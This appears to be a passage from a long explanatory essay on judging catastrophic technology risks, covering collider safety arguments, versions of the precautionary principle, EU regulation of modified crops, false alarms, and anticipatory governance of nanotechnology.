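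These figures are upper limits. Kent stresses that the real risk may well be zero, and is exactly zero if current theory is correct. But an upper limit is reassuring only if people would accept a risk that large. On the most cautious assumptions, the Moon has undergone the equivalent of about 100,000 ten-year runs of RHIC. If each run had a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying the world, the Moon would still have had about a 37 percent chance of surviving them all, so its survival can't rule out a risk of that size.

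DDH wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But at their upper limit on the risk, 1 in 500 million per year, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be about 63 percent. In the first version of their paper, BJSW said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 still left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew this claim after Kent objected, and relied on the theoretical arguments instead. Kent believed that the US government had authorised the experiments partly because of the first version, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek approval again.

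Kent asked whether anyone would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Surely nobody would have, and he argued that a 1 in 50 million chance of killing six billion is at least as bad. Alvaro de Rujula, who led the CERN panel, thought it "absurd" to multiply the risk limit by the world's population, but in the remark Kent quotes he gave no better way to judge it. Others proposed comparing the risk with the chance that a large asteroid wipes out humanity, which may be about one in a billion each year. Kent replied that an unavoidable natural danger doesn't justify adding an avoidable one.

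Kent also suggested a stricter limit, based on British nuclear waste policy, which allowed at most a one in a million annual chance of killing about five people. Scaling that limit to the death of everyone alive gives about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, or one in a million billion. Counting future generations lowers it to about 10⁻²². Kent admits that the benefits of research might justify a somewhat larger risk.

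He was right that the physicists had misread their own limits. His stricter standard is harder to apply, because very few people can be confident to one part in a million billion that they haven't made a mistake.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord and colleagues put this problem into a formula. Suppose a report finds that the chance of a disaster is one in a billion. That figure is the chance of disaster if the argument in the report is sound. The total risk is

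(risk if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed).

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is also one in a thousand. The first term is then just under one in a billion, and the second is one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. A more precise calculation that gave one in a trillion would hardly change the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a talk in which the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the chance of a black-hole disaster at less than 10⁻⁴⁰. By this formula, that number is almost irrelevant, because the chance that somebody has overlooked something must be enormously larger.

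A one in a thousand chance that a scientific argument is flawed is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if they checked them all as closely as the top journals do. Hospitals give patients the wrong dose about one or two times in a hundred, even though lives are at stake. A flaw can be in the theory, in the model that applies it, or in the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin's error was in the theory: he underestimated the age of the Earth because nobody yet knew about radioactivity. The strangelet argument based on exploding stars has around 30 steps. If each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of containing one.

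RHIC's safety argument had a gap that the experts had missed. In 2005, after the machine had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that nobody could observe the destruction of their own planet. Even in a universe where planets often blew up, every observer would live on one that had survived so far, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. After correcting for this with a model of when planets form, they still found a risk below one in a trillion per year.

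Physicists at CERN later did better by using several arguments, each meant to hold if the previous one failed. The first is that tiny black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should carry an electric charge. The Earth would then trap the ones made by cosmic rays, and it has survived them. If they somehow lost their charge without evaporating, white dwarfs and neutron stars would still be dense enough to trap them. A black hole that could destroy the Earth quickly would have destroyed those stars long ago, but astronomers can still see them.

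If three arguments each have a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a million. But if all three depend on an assumption that has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that they are all wrong is at least one in a thousand. Kent makes this point about RHIC, where the limits from astronomy partly depend on the same physics as the theoretical arguments.

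Ord and colleagues were not satisfied even by the layered argument. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC and that the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster if the argument was flawed would then have to be below 0.15 percent, which they thought was too bold to assume without further argument.

This is the weakest part of their case, because the result depends mostly on the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, and nobody knows how to estimate that. A mistake in a proof that something is safe does not make it dangerous. If the chance of disaster given a flaw were one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the total in their first example would stay at one in a billion. They partly accept this when they discuss dropping a pencil, which they consider harmless because there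 is no plausible way for it to destroy the world. Strangelets fall between a pencil and a known danger, since physicists have described a mechanism but have good reasons to think it doesn't exist. The formula can't supply the answer, so it is most useful for showing what people still need to find out.

Ord and colleagues recommend that separate teams repeat the calculation, and that one team try to show that there is a danger while another assesses the risk as objectively as it can. In an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent also wanted somebody to play devil's advocate. Such people are hard to find. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, notes that every potential expert witness on the LHC had a personal stake, either in a career in science or in their own survival. Courts didn't provide an independent check, because none of the lawsuits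 reached a ruling on the science. A judge in Hawaii dismissed one in 2008 for lack of jurisdiction.

### What made these cases tractable

For the bomb and the colliders, calculation worked about as well as anyone could hope. In both cases, physicists were asking whether one process could sustain itself, and they could answer with laws they had already tested in other settings. LA-602 only had to compare energy gained with energy lost, not predict exactly what a bomb would do to the air. Nitrogen also behaves the same way whatever precautions people take. For the colliders, similar collisions had already happened many times in nature.

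Solar geoengineering has some of these advantages, since the physics of reflected sunlight is well known and volcanoes are a partial precedent, but the rainfall over India can't be calculated from a conservation law. The effects of gene drives are harder to calculate, because although a simple inequality determines whether a rare drive tends to spread, there is no known law for what happens to a forest after one of its species disappears. Natural epidemics show how bad a disease can be, but they don't set an upper limit on how bad an engineered pathogen could be.

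A calculation can still be useful in these fields if it shows a danger. Noble and colleagues' model of gene drives didn't have to be exact to justify caution about field trials, because a drive that spreads half as well as they predicted might still escape. Anyone using the same model to show that a release was safe would need to know much more about what it leaves out.

Advanced AI has no precedent in nature, and no theory lets anyone calculate what a trained system will do, so a safety case for such a system has to depend heavily on tests and judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that people often have to act on rough expert estimates, because doing nothing is also a choice, and that the probabilities of disaster claimed for AI are "very far from tiny". When the estimated risk is that high, a small chance that the argument is flawed matters much less. Ord and colleagues note that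 it might raise an estimate from 10 percent to 10.001 percent. The larger difficulty is that the 10 percent would itself be somebody's judgement, which nobody could check against an energy balance or the Moon's survival for 4.5 billion years.

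## What does the precautionary principle require?

Governments often have to decide about a technology before anyone can calculate its dangers or test them safely. The best-known rule for such decisions is the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty about a serious harm is no reason to put off protective measures. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces support for the principle partly to cases like asbestos. Regulators disregarded the danger because nobody had proved that asbestos caused lung disease, and by the time the proof came, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

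The principle has many versions, but most combine a threatened harm, a level of uncertainty and a response. The economist Alan Randall reduced them to one form, in which regulators should apply a remedy stronger than R when the evidence of a threat is stronger than E and the threat is worse than T. People who accept this form can still disagree about what E, T and R should be.

### Three official versions

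| Version | Threatened harm | Uncertainty | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration, 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | No full scientific certainty | Governments may not use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread Statement, 1998 | Any harm to human health or the environment | Some causes and effects not fully established | Take precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity |
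| European Commission, 2000 | Harm to the environment or to human, animal or plant health beyond the level the EU accepts | A scientific evaluation that cannot determine the risk | Take proportionate measures and review them as evidence comes in |

Suppose scientists suspect, but haven't proved, that a new pesticide is killing bees. Under Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, a minister can't refuse to act merely because the proof is incomplete. She can still refuse because a ban would cost too much, or because she doesn't think the damage is serious.

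The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) is much stronger. Under it, the minister should restrict the pesticide, and the manufacturer would have to show that it was safe. According to the organisers' announcement, SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), the statement came from a meeting of 32 people in Wisconsin, including scientists, philosophers, lawyers and environmental activists. The participants believed that existing regulation, especially when based on risk assessment, had failed to protect health and the environment.

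A reasonable reading of the burden of proof is that a manufacturer must meet some standard of evidence for safety, though the Wingspread text doesn't set one. Critics often take the burden to require absolute certainty, which nobody could provide. Shifting the burden also changes companies' incentives to investigate, because a company that may sell its product until somebody proves harm has a reason not to look for it.

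The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is closer to ordinary risk management. The minister would first ask scientists to evaluate the available data, then choose a measure in proportion to the level of protection she wanted, perhaps a ban on spraying while crops are in flower. She could not aim for zero risk, and she would have to compare the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, giving health more weight than money. She could fund research or do nothing, but in some cases only a total ban would be adequate. The Commission puts the burden of proof on producers of drugs, pesticides and food additives, and decides case by case for other products. It also wanted to stop governments from using the principle as disguised protectionism.

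### When both options look dangerous

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the principle forbid every option, including doing nothing. They rule out any option that poses a threat of harm, and regulating one risk usually creates others. Sunstein thought people miss this because they concentrate on one vivid danger and overlook the rest. He did not object to weak versions such as Principle 15, and he accepted a narrower principle against catastrophes.

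*The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013) describes a case that fits his objection well. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, caught a new strain of flu resembling the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918–19, and one of them died. President Gerald Ford's experts voted unanimously to vaccinate all Americans. Ford later said, "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution."

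The epidemic never came. About 40 million people had the vaccine before officials suspended the programme over a rare nerve disease, Guillain-Barré syndrome. By mid-December they knew of 107 cases and six deaths. The disease affected roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, and fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. Both the flu and the vaccine were threats to human health that scientists didn't fully understand. A minister who took the Wingspread wording literally would have had to vaccinate everyone because of the flu, but also withhold the vaccine from everyone because of its own risks.

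### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) restricted the principle to a small class of decisions. He started from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. As a general rule this is far too timid. If one option pays 7 or 6 and another pays 15 or 5, maximin selects the first, which gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. In the earlier worked example about waiting, it would forbid deployment however unlikely the irreversible harm was. Gardiner therefore proposed using maximin only when four conditions hold:

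1. Nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence.
2. People care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic.

This removes Sunstein's contradiction, because Gardiner's principle applies only when people find the worst outcome of the cautious option acceptable. When every option could end in disaster, people have to decide some other way. Because of the second condition, the principle also doesn't apply to many useful technologies, such as a new cancer drug, since patients care a great deal about what it might do for them.

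The fourth condition is awkward to combine with the first, because people who can't estimate probabilities still have to decide which disasters are too fanciful to count. Hopster, like Gardiner, thinks a doom scenario must be at least minimally plausible to justify precautions. The philosopher David Resnik would judge plausibility by scientific arguments, such as a precedent or an analogy with a known harm, rather than by a numerical probability. By that standard, a threat can be plausible and still extremely unlikely, as strangelets arguably were.

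Even careful people may disagree about which option is the cautious one. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagined a lake that seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, but would harm animals that drink the water. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5, the outcomes are:

| Choice | Iron saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
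| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin favours doing nothing, because its worst result is −12, compared with −17 for adding iron. A rival rule, minimax regret, compares each result with the best one achievable in the same circumstances. Adding iron can be at most 5 worse than the alternative, and doing nothing can be 7 worse, so this rule favours adding iron. Hansson preferred maximin because he took precaution to mean avoiding the worst case. *There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, rejects the search for a single rule and argues that a few practices from navigation match people's intuitions better.

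### Steel's test of consistency

The philosopher Daniel Steel keeps the principle broad but restricts how people may make it specific. Uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction in the face of a serious threat, and the harm, the evidence and the response must be in proportion. For Steel, this means that the version of the principle that prescribes a precaution must not also recommend against it. People should choose the least burdensome precaution that passes this test.

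US regulation of bacon shows how this could work. Nitrites in cured meat prevent botulism, a rare but often fatal food poisoning, but scientists found that they could also form substances that cause cancer. A ban on nitrites, debated in the late 1970s, would have reduced one serious threat and increased another, so any rule that justified the ban would also have justified rejecting it. As Hansen and Tickner recount, the Department of Agriculture instead required less nitrite, together with a form of vitamin C or a similar compound that blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon was free of measurable amounts of the cancer-causing substances, and it was still protected against botulism.

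Steel would set the evidence requirement as low as possible without making the rule contradict itself. In the flu case, a rule that counted every conceivable side effect would have forbidden both vaccinating and not vaccinating. A rule that counted only threats predicted by an accepted theory would have favored vaccinating, because three widely held theories of flu cycles suggested that the virus would return, and nobody had yet connected the new vaccine with nerve disease. Vaccination turned out to be unnecessary, which shows that a consistent rule can still lead to the wrong choice if the science behind it is wrong.

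Finding the cheapest adequate measure also requires some prediction. One adviser proposed making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Some officials thought this would be too slow. In the 1957 pandemic, doctors had used only about a quarter of the available doses before massive outbreaks began.

### The ruin argument

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, defend a strong version of the principle for a few extreme cases, where harm could spread through a whole system and be irreversible. In those cases, they want whoever proposes an action to show with near-certainty that it is safe. They call such harm ruin, after the gambler who loses everything and can't keep playing. For local harms they accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis. To the objection that the principle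 leads to paralysis, they reply that a person crossing the road risks one life rather than everyone's.

Their main argument is about repetition. If each decision carries an independent chance p of ruin, the chance of ruin over n decisions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each decision carries a 0.1 percent chance of ruin, the total chance is about 1 percent over ten decisions, 10 percent over a hundred and 63 percent over a thousand. Each decision may look reasonable, but a society that keeps making such decisions will probably destroy itself. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable.

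The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on how the risks are related. In every row of this table, the first decision has a 0.1 percent chance of ruin.

| Assumption | Chance of ruin over 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|
| Every decision carries its own independent risk | 63% |
| Equal chances that every decision carries a 0.2 percent risk or that none carries any | 43% |
| The risk halves after each decision | 0.2% |
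| A 0.1 percent chance that the technology is fatal at first use, and otherwise no risk | 0.1% |

Repeating the decisions adds less risk when they share an unknown, as in the second and last rows, than when they are independent. In the last row it adds none, because a technology that doesn't cause ruin the first time won't cause it later. Dependence between decisions therefore makes ruin less likely if the average risk stays the same. Taleb and colleagues say that ruin is more likely under a different kind of interdependence, in which connections between places allow one failure to spread everywhere.

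The independent case is a fair model of a risk that people take repeatedly, such as keeping thousands of missiles on alert or handling dangerous viruses in many laboratories every year. It is a poor model of a single experiment, or of a technology whose risk falls as engineers learn. Taleb and colleagues rightly warn that surviving a few rounds of Russian roulette doesn't make the game safe. In the second row, surviving ten decisions would lower the chance that the technology is dangerous only from 50 to 49.5 percent, while surviving 500 would lower it to about 27 percent.

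They also argue that ruin is infinitely bad, so any chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. This argument would rule out too much, because even a chance of 10⁻⁴⁰ multiplied by infinity is infinite. Yet they describe a rise in the probability of ruin from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰ as not very worrying, and they treat everyday risks as practically zero because life has survived trillions of natural variations. That is sensible, but it means they too are judging whether a probability is small enough to ignore.

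Sunstein's objection applies again when holding back a technology also risks ruin. Suppose using the technology once carries a 0.1 percent chance of ruin but removes a hazard that carries a 0.01 percent chance every year. Over a century, the risk from the hazard adds up to about 1 percent, ten times the risk from the technology. Taleb and colleagues would still distrust the technology, since they think new interventions almost always have unforeseen effects and it is usually wiser to remove whatever causes a threat. That is good general advice, but it depends on a judgment about which risk is larger, and treating ruin as infinite harm doesn't help us compare the risks when both options could lead to ruin.

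The part of their paper on genetically modified crops is weaker. They would allow small amounts of nuclear energy, because an accident harms a limited area, but would severely limit modified crops, which can cross with wild plants and reach almost everyone through food. They show that a modified gene can spread widely, but not that it could cause ruin. When asked whether they are biologists, they reply that an expert on roulette odds doesn't need to be a carpenter. But calculating the odds requires knowing the possible outcomes, and whether modified maize could cause ruin is partly a question for biologists.

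### Modified crops in Europe

European Directive 2001/18 turns precaution into a procedure for releasing genetically modified organisms. Developers may reduce containment and increase the scale of release only in steps, and only if the results of each step show that the next is acceptable. They start in a laboratory or greenhouse, where separate containment rules mostly apply.

A developer needs written consent from a national authority to run a field trial, and the authority normally has 90 days to respond. The application must assess immediate, delayed and indirect effects and include a monitoring plan. After the trial, the developer must report the results. Authorities can change or stop a trial if new evidence of danger appears.

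Before selling the organism, the developer must test it satisfactorily in the field, in the kinds of ecosystem it could affect. Other EU countries can then object to the application. Consent lasts at most ten years, and the developer must label the product and keep monitoring it. The procedure is precautionary, but it depends on trial and error, because the early steps are meant to reveal mistakes while they are small. It works for an organism that stays where people put it, but much less well for a gene drive.

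The EU's precautionary approach has brought long delays and considerable expense. The EU approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004, and a World Trade Organization panel later found that it had caused undue delay. BASF waited more than 13 years for permission to grow its Amflora starch potato, then gave up selling it within two years. The only modified crop that European farmers grow commercially is an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998, before the directive existed. In 2011 the consultancy Phillips McDougall surveyed large developers for an industry association and put the average cost of bringing a new modified trait to market at $136 million, including about $35 million for regulatory approvals around the world, not only in Europe.

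Much of the delay came from politics. The EU's food safety agency gave a favourable opinion on another insect-resistant maize in 2005, but national governments were still deadlocked over it in 2014, thirteen years after the developer applied. A step-by-step rule loses much of its value if a good result at one step doesn't lead to the next. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from most of these requirements.

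It is harder to say what Europeans gained. They have had no disaster from modified crops, but neither have Americans, even though almost 90 percent of their corn was modified by 2014. Taleb and colleagues would reply that this record is far too short to prove safety. But if the danger is as global as they fear, European caution doesn't protect Europeans while American farmers plant the crops.

### How common are false alarms?

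Critics of precaution say it leads governments to regulate dangers that don't exist. To check this for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts from industry, universities and campaign groups, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They counted a case as a confirmed false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the risk wasn't real. They relied first on international scientific panels, then on national agencies, and on individual studies where neither had reviewed the subject.

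Only four cases passed. The first was the swine flu programme. The second was a warning label that the US government required on saccharin in 1977 because the sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats, by a mechanism that does not seem to operate in people. The third was a decision to plant extra corn in 1971 for fear of a blight that turned out to be mild. In the fourth, the FDA withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 and approved no new uses of food irradiation until the 1980s.

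In about a third of the 88 cases, the danger was real. Acid rain, for example, had damaged high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the eastern United States, though critics had dismissed it. In another third, the evidence was still unsettled. The remaining cases included scares that led to no regulation and precautions that created new risks.

This is good evidence that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable, but much weaker evidence for Hansen and Tickner's larger conclusion that false alarms are rare and fear of them is "misplaced". Most of the cases came from four books and articles, so the study doesn't show what share of all precautionary rules were mistaken. Among the cases with a clear verdict, four were false alarms and about 29 were real dangers, so roughly one in eight was a false alarm.

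The definition also leaves out some harmful mistakes. The false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism led many British parents to refuse the vaccine, but this case doesn't count because no government restricted the vaccine. Mobile phones were among the unsettled cases in 2013. In a 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization, Ken Karipidis and colleagues found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer.

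A ban can also prevent people from learning that it was a mistake, as in Gans's model of learning by use. Of the four confirmed cases, only food irradiation involved keeping a technology off the market, and researchers could settle that case by feeding irradiated food to animals. But they may never find out whether a crop nobody planted would have been harmless.

### Rules in favour of innovation

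In 2004 the philosopher Max More proposed a proactionary principle to protect people's freedom to experiment and innovate. Under this principle, anyone who wants to restrict a technology should judge its risks by the available science instead of popular fears, and count both the harm the restriction would do and the benefits people would lose. More also wanted restrictions to be proportionate, and he gave irreversible effects priority over temporary ones.

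The innovation principle is more modest. The heads of twelve large companies, including chemical manufacturers, proposed it to the EU in 2013. They asked that lawmakers consider the effect on innovation when drafting any precautionary legislation. Campaigners objected that companies would use it to weaken health and environmental rules. That worry about its sponsors is reasonable, but the request adds little to the Commission's guidelines of 2000, which already required officials to examine the costs of both acting and not acting.

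Both principles are useful reminders of the harm caused by delay, which people easily overlook. They also fit most technologies better than the Wingspread Statement does, since most mistakes are local and correctable. More's principle is less suitable where one person's experiment could permanently affect everyone else. A biologist who released a self-spreading gene drive would be using her own freedom to experiment, but she would also be deciding for every country the animals could reach.

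## How does anticipatory governance work, and does it help?

Anticipatory governance starts while scientists are still deciding what to work on. Regulators usually apply a precautionary rule later, once somebody has pointed to a possible harm, and by then developers may have spent years choosing materials, designs and uses. The political scientist David Guston developed the approach with colleagues at Arizona State University, using nanotechnology as the test case.

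In *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, Guston (2010) defines anticipatory governance as a society-wide capacity to act on many kinds of information and manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". The quoted phrase is his response to the Collingridge dilemma. He distinguishes anticipating, which he links to capability, from predicting. For example, a school can hold a fire drill without predicting a fire, and the drill may also help in a gas leak that nobody had thought of.

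Guston looks for a path between two extremes, "doing" and "banning". Licences, liability, standards, testing, codes of conduct, treaties and protest all fall between them. He also counts decisions inside laboratories as governance.

Anticipatory governance is meant to leave scientists, officials and the public better prepared to decide, while the precautionary principle gives a rule for when to act, so a government can use both. But because anticipatory governance has no such rule, it is hard to say when it has failed.

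Arizona State's Center for Nanotechnology in Society put the idea into practice. A 2003 law had required the US nanotechnology programme to seek regular public input and bring social concerns into research. The National Science Foundation gave the centre $6.2 million for 2005 to 2010, which paid for work on foresight and public engagement, and for integrating social scientists into laboratories.

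### Rehearsing several futures

The centre's staff practised foresight by writing several plausible futures and getting people to discuss them, instead of planning for the most likely one. They based short fictional scenes on the scientific literature, and working scientists corrected the technical mistakes. In one scene, a brain chip streams information to its owner overnight, but the owner eventually can't sleep without wearing a magnetic cage. In another, a company sequences DNA from sewage and compares it with a national register to track individuals.

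Nobody can fairly judge these scenes as forecasts. No company sells such a chip, but the sewage scene looks less far-fetched than it once did. In 2023 a University of Florida team reported accidentally collecting human DNA from the environment, including river water, while studying wildlife.

The centre also ran three scenario workshops. One was for a laboratory developing a table-top device to detect disease in small samples of blood, urine or saliva before symptoms appear. Guston reports that this workshop changed the focus of the laboratory's research, though he doesn't say how. Another was for a team entering a competition to make liquid fuel from sunlight, and the third was about possible futures for anticipatory governance itself.

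The staff found they had no good account of what makes a future plausible, so they started a separate project on the question. Guston thinks plausibility might complement probability or even replace it. The idea is attractive when nobody can estimate the probabilities, but as with Gardiner's version of precaution, somebody still has to decide what is too fanciful to discuss.

### The National Citizens' Technology Forum

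The centre held its largest public engagement exercise in March 2008. *National Citizens' Technology Forum* (Hamlett, Cobb and Guston, 2008) describes how 74 people considered the use of converging technologies to enhance human abilities. They met at six sites, in New Hampshire, Georgia, Wisconsin, Colorado, Arizona and California. The organisers adapted the Danish consensus conference, in which ordinary citizens question experts and agree on recommendations to parliament.

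Participants first filled in a questionnaire and read a 61-page briefing, which included the brain-chip and sewage scenes. They spent a weekend in their local groups, then joined the other sites for nine two-hour online sessions, some of which included experts. On a second weekend, each group wrote a report that all its members could support. Participants then answered a second questionnaire. Each received $500.

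| Opinion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat certain that the benefits of enhancement exceed the risks | 82% | 66% |
| Worried about these technologies | 65% | 80% |
| Hopeful about them | 98% | 98% |
| Government should guarantee access if most people can't afford them | 57% | 63% |
| Insurers should pay for most enhancements | 74% | 55% |
| People should avoid technologies that interfere with natural human development | 39% | 53% |

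Support for government spending on enhancement research fell from 7.3 to 6.3 on an 11-point scale. At the start, participants favoured both bionic eyes and implants that catch diseases early. By the end, they supported only the implants and opposed the other four enhancements they were asked about.

The forum's participants learned a good deal, with their average score on six factual questions rising from 4 to 5.3. Another question asked whether the risks exceeded the benefits, and the share answering "no opinion" fell from 55 to 3 percent. Among those with an opinion, the share who thought the benefits were greater fell only slightly, from about 51 to 47 percent, but the share who thought the risks were greater rose from about 13 to 29 percent. So the forum mostly helped people form opinions, though it also made a minority more wary.

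| Recommendation or concern | Sites out of six |
|---|---|
| Effective regulation; better public information | 6 |
| Fair access; treating disease before enhancing healthy people; safety monitoring; public and private investment | 5 |
| A formal role for ethics; privacy; the role of health insurance | 4 |
| Military or terrorist use; environmental damage; the right to refuse enhancement | 3 |

These are sensible recommendations, but many of them would suit almost any powerful medical technology. It is unclear how much a month of deliberation added beyond what a good survey or an afternoon's discussion would have produced. Cobb (2011) says in *Creating informed public opinion* that this format isn't obviously better than cheaper ways to inform public opinion.

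The organisers chose 89 people from more than 350 applicants, of whom at most 73 answered both questionnaires. Each person therefore accounts for about 1.4 percentage points, and the rise in support for guaranteed access represents roughly four people. Participants were also unusually liberal, with 44 percent Democrats and 9 percent Republicans, compared with 36 and 27 percent nationally.

There was no control group either. Cobb notes that talking to friends, or expecting to take part, could have changed people's views. The briefing could have changed them too, since somebody who reads about a brain chip that ruins its owner's sleep may well become more worried about brain chips. Different scenes might have produced different opinions.

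Critics of group deliberation worry that people give in to the majority. Hamlett and colleagues found little sign of this, since 81 percent of participants personally endorsed almost every major point in their group's report. That is mildly reassuring, but after a month spent reaching agreement, participants may not be able to tell whether the group persuaded them or wore them down.

### Social scientists in the laboratory

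The political scientist Erik Fisher took the method into laboratories. He developed it during a three-year study in which he worked alongside engineers. In *Midstream Modulation of Technology*, Fisher, Mahajan and Mitcham call it midstream modulation. "Midstream" is the stage between funding the research and turning the results into a product. Researchers make many small decisions at this stage, usually without an ethics committee or a regulator present. "Modulation" means nudging those decisions rather than taking control of the project.

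The method has three stages. Suppose a student growing carbon nanotubes uses a certain metal catalyst because the previous student did. In the first stage, social and environmental considerations already affect her work, whether or not she notices them. In the second, the visiting social scientist asks why she chose that catalyst, what else she could have used and what happens to the waste, and she becomes aware that she is making a choice with wider effects. In the third, she compares the waste from two catalysts before the next experiment and takes it into account when choosing between them.

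Fisher's later project, Socio-Technical Integration Research, trained ten doctoral students to carry out twenty such studies in North America, Western Europe and East Asia. The standard study lasts 12 weeks, and the visitor regularly discusses the observations with the researchers. According to Guston, the researchers typically became more aware of the wider aspects of their work, laboratory practice changed, and contact continued after the study.

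"Changes in laboratory practice" could mean anything from a new waste container to an abandoned project, and Guston doesn't say how many laboratories changed or by how much. The laboratories had also agreed to take part, so they may have been more open to change than most. Still, this part of anticipatory governance comes closest to altering a technology directly, because the person in the discussion also runs the experiment.

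The centre also tried shorter visits. One team attended five of a laboratory's regular meetings over a semester. The researchers there mostly wanted to discuss the treatment of their animals, many of them primates, which was a present concern and required no scenario. Preliminary evaluations suggested that such visits could shift the laboratory members' outlook.

Guston wants foresight, engagement and integration to work together, as *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology* (Barben, Fisher and colleagues, 2008) had argued. Citizens need scenarios to discuss, and the visiting social scientist, who might otherwise substitute personal values for the public's, needs to know what citizens care about. The combination is expensive, and Guston warned in 2010 that the programme funding the centre was due to end.

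### Responsible innovation

In *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013), Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten proposed a closely related approach for British research. They define responsible innovation as taking care of the future through collective stewardship of science and innovation, and describe four dimensions:

- **Anticipation:** researchers and others ask what might happen, including effects nobody intends.
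- **Reflexivity:** they examine their own assumptions, purposes and commitments.
- **Inclusion:** they involve the public and other people with a stake in the work.
- **Responsiveness:** they change direction when they learn something that calls for it.

Responsiveness is the most important addition because it requires somebody to be able to act on findings from the other three. Without it, a laboratory can hold excellent workshops and then do what it had already planned.

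Stilgoe and his co-authors discuss SPICE, a British geoengineering project that planned to spray water from a balloon. Its funders made the balloon test conditional on a review. The reviewers asked about safety and legal compliance, and about how the team explained its purpose, considered future uses and learned what the public thought. They wanted more work on the wider questions before the test went ahead. Because the test depended on their review, they had some control over a decision, unlike the citizens' forum.

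In practice, many exercises leave out the question of what a technology is for. *Enacting anticipatory heuristics* (2023) examines 17 published exercises from responsible innovation and related approaches. Most explore the effects a technology might have, and only five explicitly address its purpose. Some of those five still take the technology for granted and focus on how to make it acceptable or find it a profitable niche. The selection isn't exhaustive, but it suggests a weakness. If the public can't reject a technology as unnecessary, it can only help improve a plan that others have already chosen.

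### Nordmann's objection

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher who had been rapporteur for the European report on converging technologies, thought much of the ethical debate about nanotechnology had lost touch with reality. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) describes the mistake of turning a remote possibility into an urgent duty. People argue, for example, that if molecular manufacturing becomes possible within 20 to 50 years, we must prepare for global abundance and reorganise the economy. They then forget the "if" and debate the consequences as though the technology were on its way.

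Nordmann's most practical complaint is that ethical attention is scarce. An ethicist who spends a year on whether everyone has a right to immortality can't spend that year studying toxic nanoparticles. Speculation also helps promoters, because a serious debate about a technology's dangers makes it look more likely to work. He contrasts such speculation with the response to global warming, where people first looked for evidence that the trend was real and then discussed what to do about it.

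Nordmann's doubts about molecular manufacturing have held up so far, but he also mocked an extrapolation about brain implants that turned out to be less foolish than he suggested. Paralysed patients could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, a minute in 2006. The record of a workshop suggested that they might approach the speed of natural speech by 2020. That date was too early, but in 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues reported an implant that let a paralysed woman communicate at 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation.

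He also doubted that such devices would lead to anything like reading thoughts. The 2023 implant decoded words the patient was trying to say, not her private thoughts. Even so, Colorado passed a law protecting neural data in 2024, so the people who discussed the privacy of brain signals in 2006 were early but not wasting their time.

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann that thought experiments are speculative too, and philosophers find them useful. Nordmann answers in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation* that people who use a thought experiment know its premise is imaginary. He objects to people who forget this. A stronger reply to Nordmann is that a bad enough outcome deserves some preparation even if it is unlikely. But people still need a rough idea of how unlikely it is, and the "if and then" habit makes it easy to skip that estimate.

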